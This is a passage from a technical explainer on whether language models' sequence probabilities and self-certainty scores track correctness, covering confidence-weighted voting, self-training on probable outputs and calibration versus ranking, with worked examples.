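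These outputs were limited to 3,072 tokens, and the post-trained Qwen3 models ran with their thinking mode off. With it on, they often reached the limit before answering. The results therefore describe short written reasoning by fairly small models and may not hold for much longer reasoning.

### Flagging hard questions and choosing among answers

A relation can be positive across questions and absent within a single question. This invented example has two questions with three sampled answers each.

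| Question | Most probable answer | Second | Least probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −8, right | −10, wrong | −12, right |
| Hard | −28, wrong | −30, right | −32, wrong |

Over all six answers, log-probability has an AUROC of 0.67. If a system kept the three most probable answers and passed the rest to a person, two of the three it kept would be right, compared with one if it kept the three least probable. But within each question, the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Picking the most probable answer to each question gives one right answer out of two, the same as picking at random.

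A difficult question, such as one on an unfamiliar topic or one that can be approached in many ways, lowers the probability of every answer the model writes, right or wrong. Answers to the same question differ in probability mostly because of their wording, level of detail and length, which have little to do with whether they are right. Likelihood followed the same pattern in translation, where it was better at finding sentences that are hard to translate than at ranking two translations of one sentence.

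### Choosing answers by confidence

The most common way to choose among sampled solutions is to take the most frequent answer, which researchers call self-consistency or majority voting. This method ignores probabilities. Zenn and Geiping found that weighting the votes by probability often made the result worse for low-temperature samples. If probability is unrelated to correctness among the answers to a question, the weights only add noise. Raw sequence probabilities would also make very uneven weights. A solution with a log-probability of −100 would count 22,026 times as much as one with −110, so in practice a single solution would decide the vote.

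Kang and colleagues had more success with self-certainty, the measure of how far each next-token distribution is from uniform. Choosing the solution with the highest self-certainty was still less accurate than majority voting on mathematics problems with clear final answers, for the same number of samples. They attribute this partly to a few solutions with misleadingly high scores. Their remedy uses only the order of the scores. With $N$ solutions, the one at rank $r$ gets

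$$v(r) = (N - r + 1)^p$$

votes, where $p$ sets how much confidence matters. Take six solutions whose answers, from most to least confident, are A, B, B, C, C, C. With $p = 0$, every solution has one vote and C wins. With $p = 1$, A gets 6 votes, B gets 5 + 4 = 9 and C gets 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so B wins. With $p = 3$, A wins on the strength of one confident solution.

Kang and colleagues report that this weighted vote consistently beat plain majority voting on reasoning tasks, across different sample counts and difficulty levels. The gain depends on a suitable value of $p$, and voting requires answers that a program can match. For open-ended outputs, they instead selected the response with the highest self-certainty. This did better than greedy decoding and better than asking the model to pick the most consistent of its own responses.

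They also suggest why an average over tokens can reveal a mistake that perplexity does not. In one of their examples, a model factors a quadratic equation wrongly in its first step and then calculates correctly from there. Perplexity in the later steps was similar to that of a correct solution, while self-certainty was lower throughout. This is only one example, but it suggests that after a mistake, the next token may still be easy to predict even though the rest of the distribution has changed.

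Self-certainty's results for choosing among solutions do not carry over to flagging errors in factual answers. In tests by Agnimo and colleagues, it performed close to chance on all four tasks and well below sequence probability on short answers. The models and tasks were different, so the results are not directly comparable, but they are a reason to test a score on the decision it will be used for. Zenn and Geiping group self-certainty with *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), which also selects from a pool of outputs by confidence, and observe that every such criterion depends on an assumption about what correct outputs look like.

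### Training on a model's own confidence

If a model's more confident answers were reliably better, developers could improve it without anyone grading its answers. They could reward it for outputs to which it assigns high probability, or train it on its own most probable solutions. Zenn and Geiping cite an earlier method that uses sequence likelihood as a reward, and their analysis helps to predict when such training should work.

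Consider training that rewards a new model $q$ for outputs that the original model $P$ finds probable, with a bonus for keeping its outputs varied:

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[\log P(y \mid x)\bigr] + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,H(q)$$

The distribution that maximises this is the power distribution from the previous comparison. Without the entropy bonus, the model would end up giving only its single most probable output. For any property $f$ of an output, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the effect of sharpening the distribution a little more is

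$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{P_\alpha}[f(y)] = \text{Cov}_{P_\alpha}\bigl(f(y),\, \log P(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Accuracy on a question therefore rises only if its right answers are more probable than its wrong ones. Zenn and Geiping found that, on most benchmarks, this relation between probability and correctness is centred on zero.

A simple case shows how such training can help at first and then stall. Suppose a model has two possible answers to every question and gives one of them a probability of 0.6. That answer is right on three quarters of the questions, so the model's accuracy is 55%. Sharpening with $\alpha = 4$ turns 0.6 into 0.84 and raises accuracy to 67%. With further sharpening, the model comes to give its favoured answer every time, so its confidence approaches 100% but its accuracy approaches only 75%. Majority voting would have reached 75% without any training.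 If the favoured answer had been right on only half the questions, accuracy would have stayed at 50% while confidence rose just as much.

Zenn and Geiping also fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on their own outputs, which were generated with best-of-N and the two power sampling methods. They trained the models on half of each benchmark's questions and tested them on the other half. On MATH500, where more probable outputs are more often correct, training on power samples often improved the results. On the other benchmarks the results were mixed, and training on ordinary low-temperature samples often worked better than training on the more probable ones.

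They conclude that self-improvement based on probability may need a model that is already fairly accurate. They found that probability tracked correctness more closely on benchmarks where the models were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. The points cluster by benchmark, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated points would. But the conclusion agrees with the simple case above, in which sharpening helps only where the model's most probable answer is usually right.

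### Good rankings from poorly calibrated models

Post-trained models are often overconfident, but their probabilities can still separate right answers from wrong ones. In tests by Aichberger and colleagues, the greedy answer's score had an average AUROC of 0.73 for base models and 0.71 for post-trained ones. Zenn and Geiping found mostly positive correlations across questions for post-trained models and more varied ones for base models. This somewhat surprised them because base models are usually thought to be better calibrated, although correlation does not measure calibration.

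This invented example shows how post-training can spoil calibration without affecting the ranking.

| Group of questions | Share right | Base model's score | Post-trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 50% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Easy | 70% | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The base model's scores match its accuracy, while the post-trained model's are too high by 0.45 on average. But both models' scores rank the three groups in the same order, so their AUROCs are identical. Training that rewards right answers can make a model overconfident without changing its AUROC, as long as the model remains least confident on the hardest questions.

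A developer who wants a person to check the least certain fifth of the answers only needs to rank them, and can use the post-trained model's unadjusted scores unless nearly all of them are close to 1. But a rule that accepts every answer scoring at least 0.95 would accept the answers to both the medium and the easy questions, and only 60% of those answers are right if the two groups are the same size.
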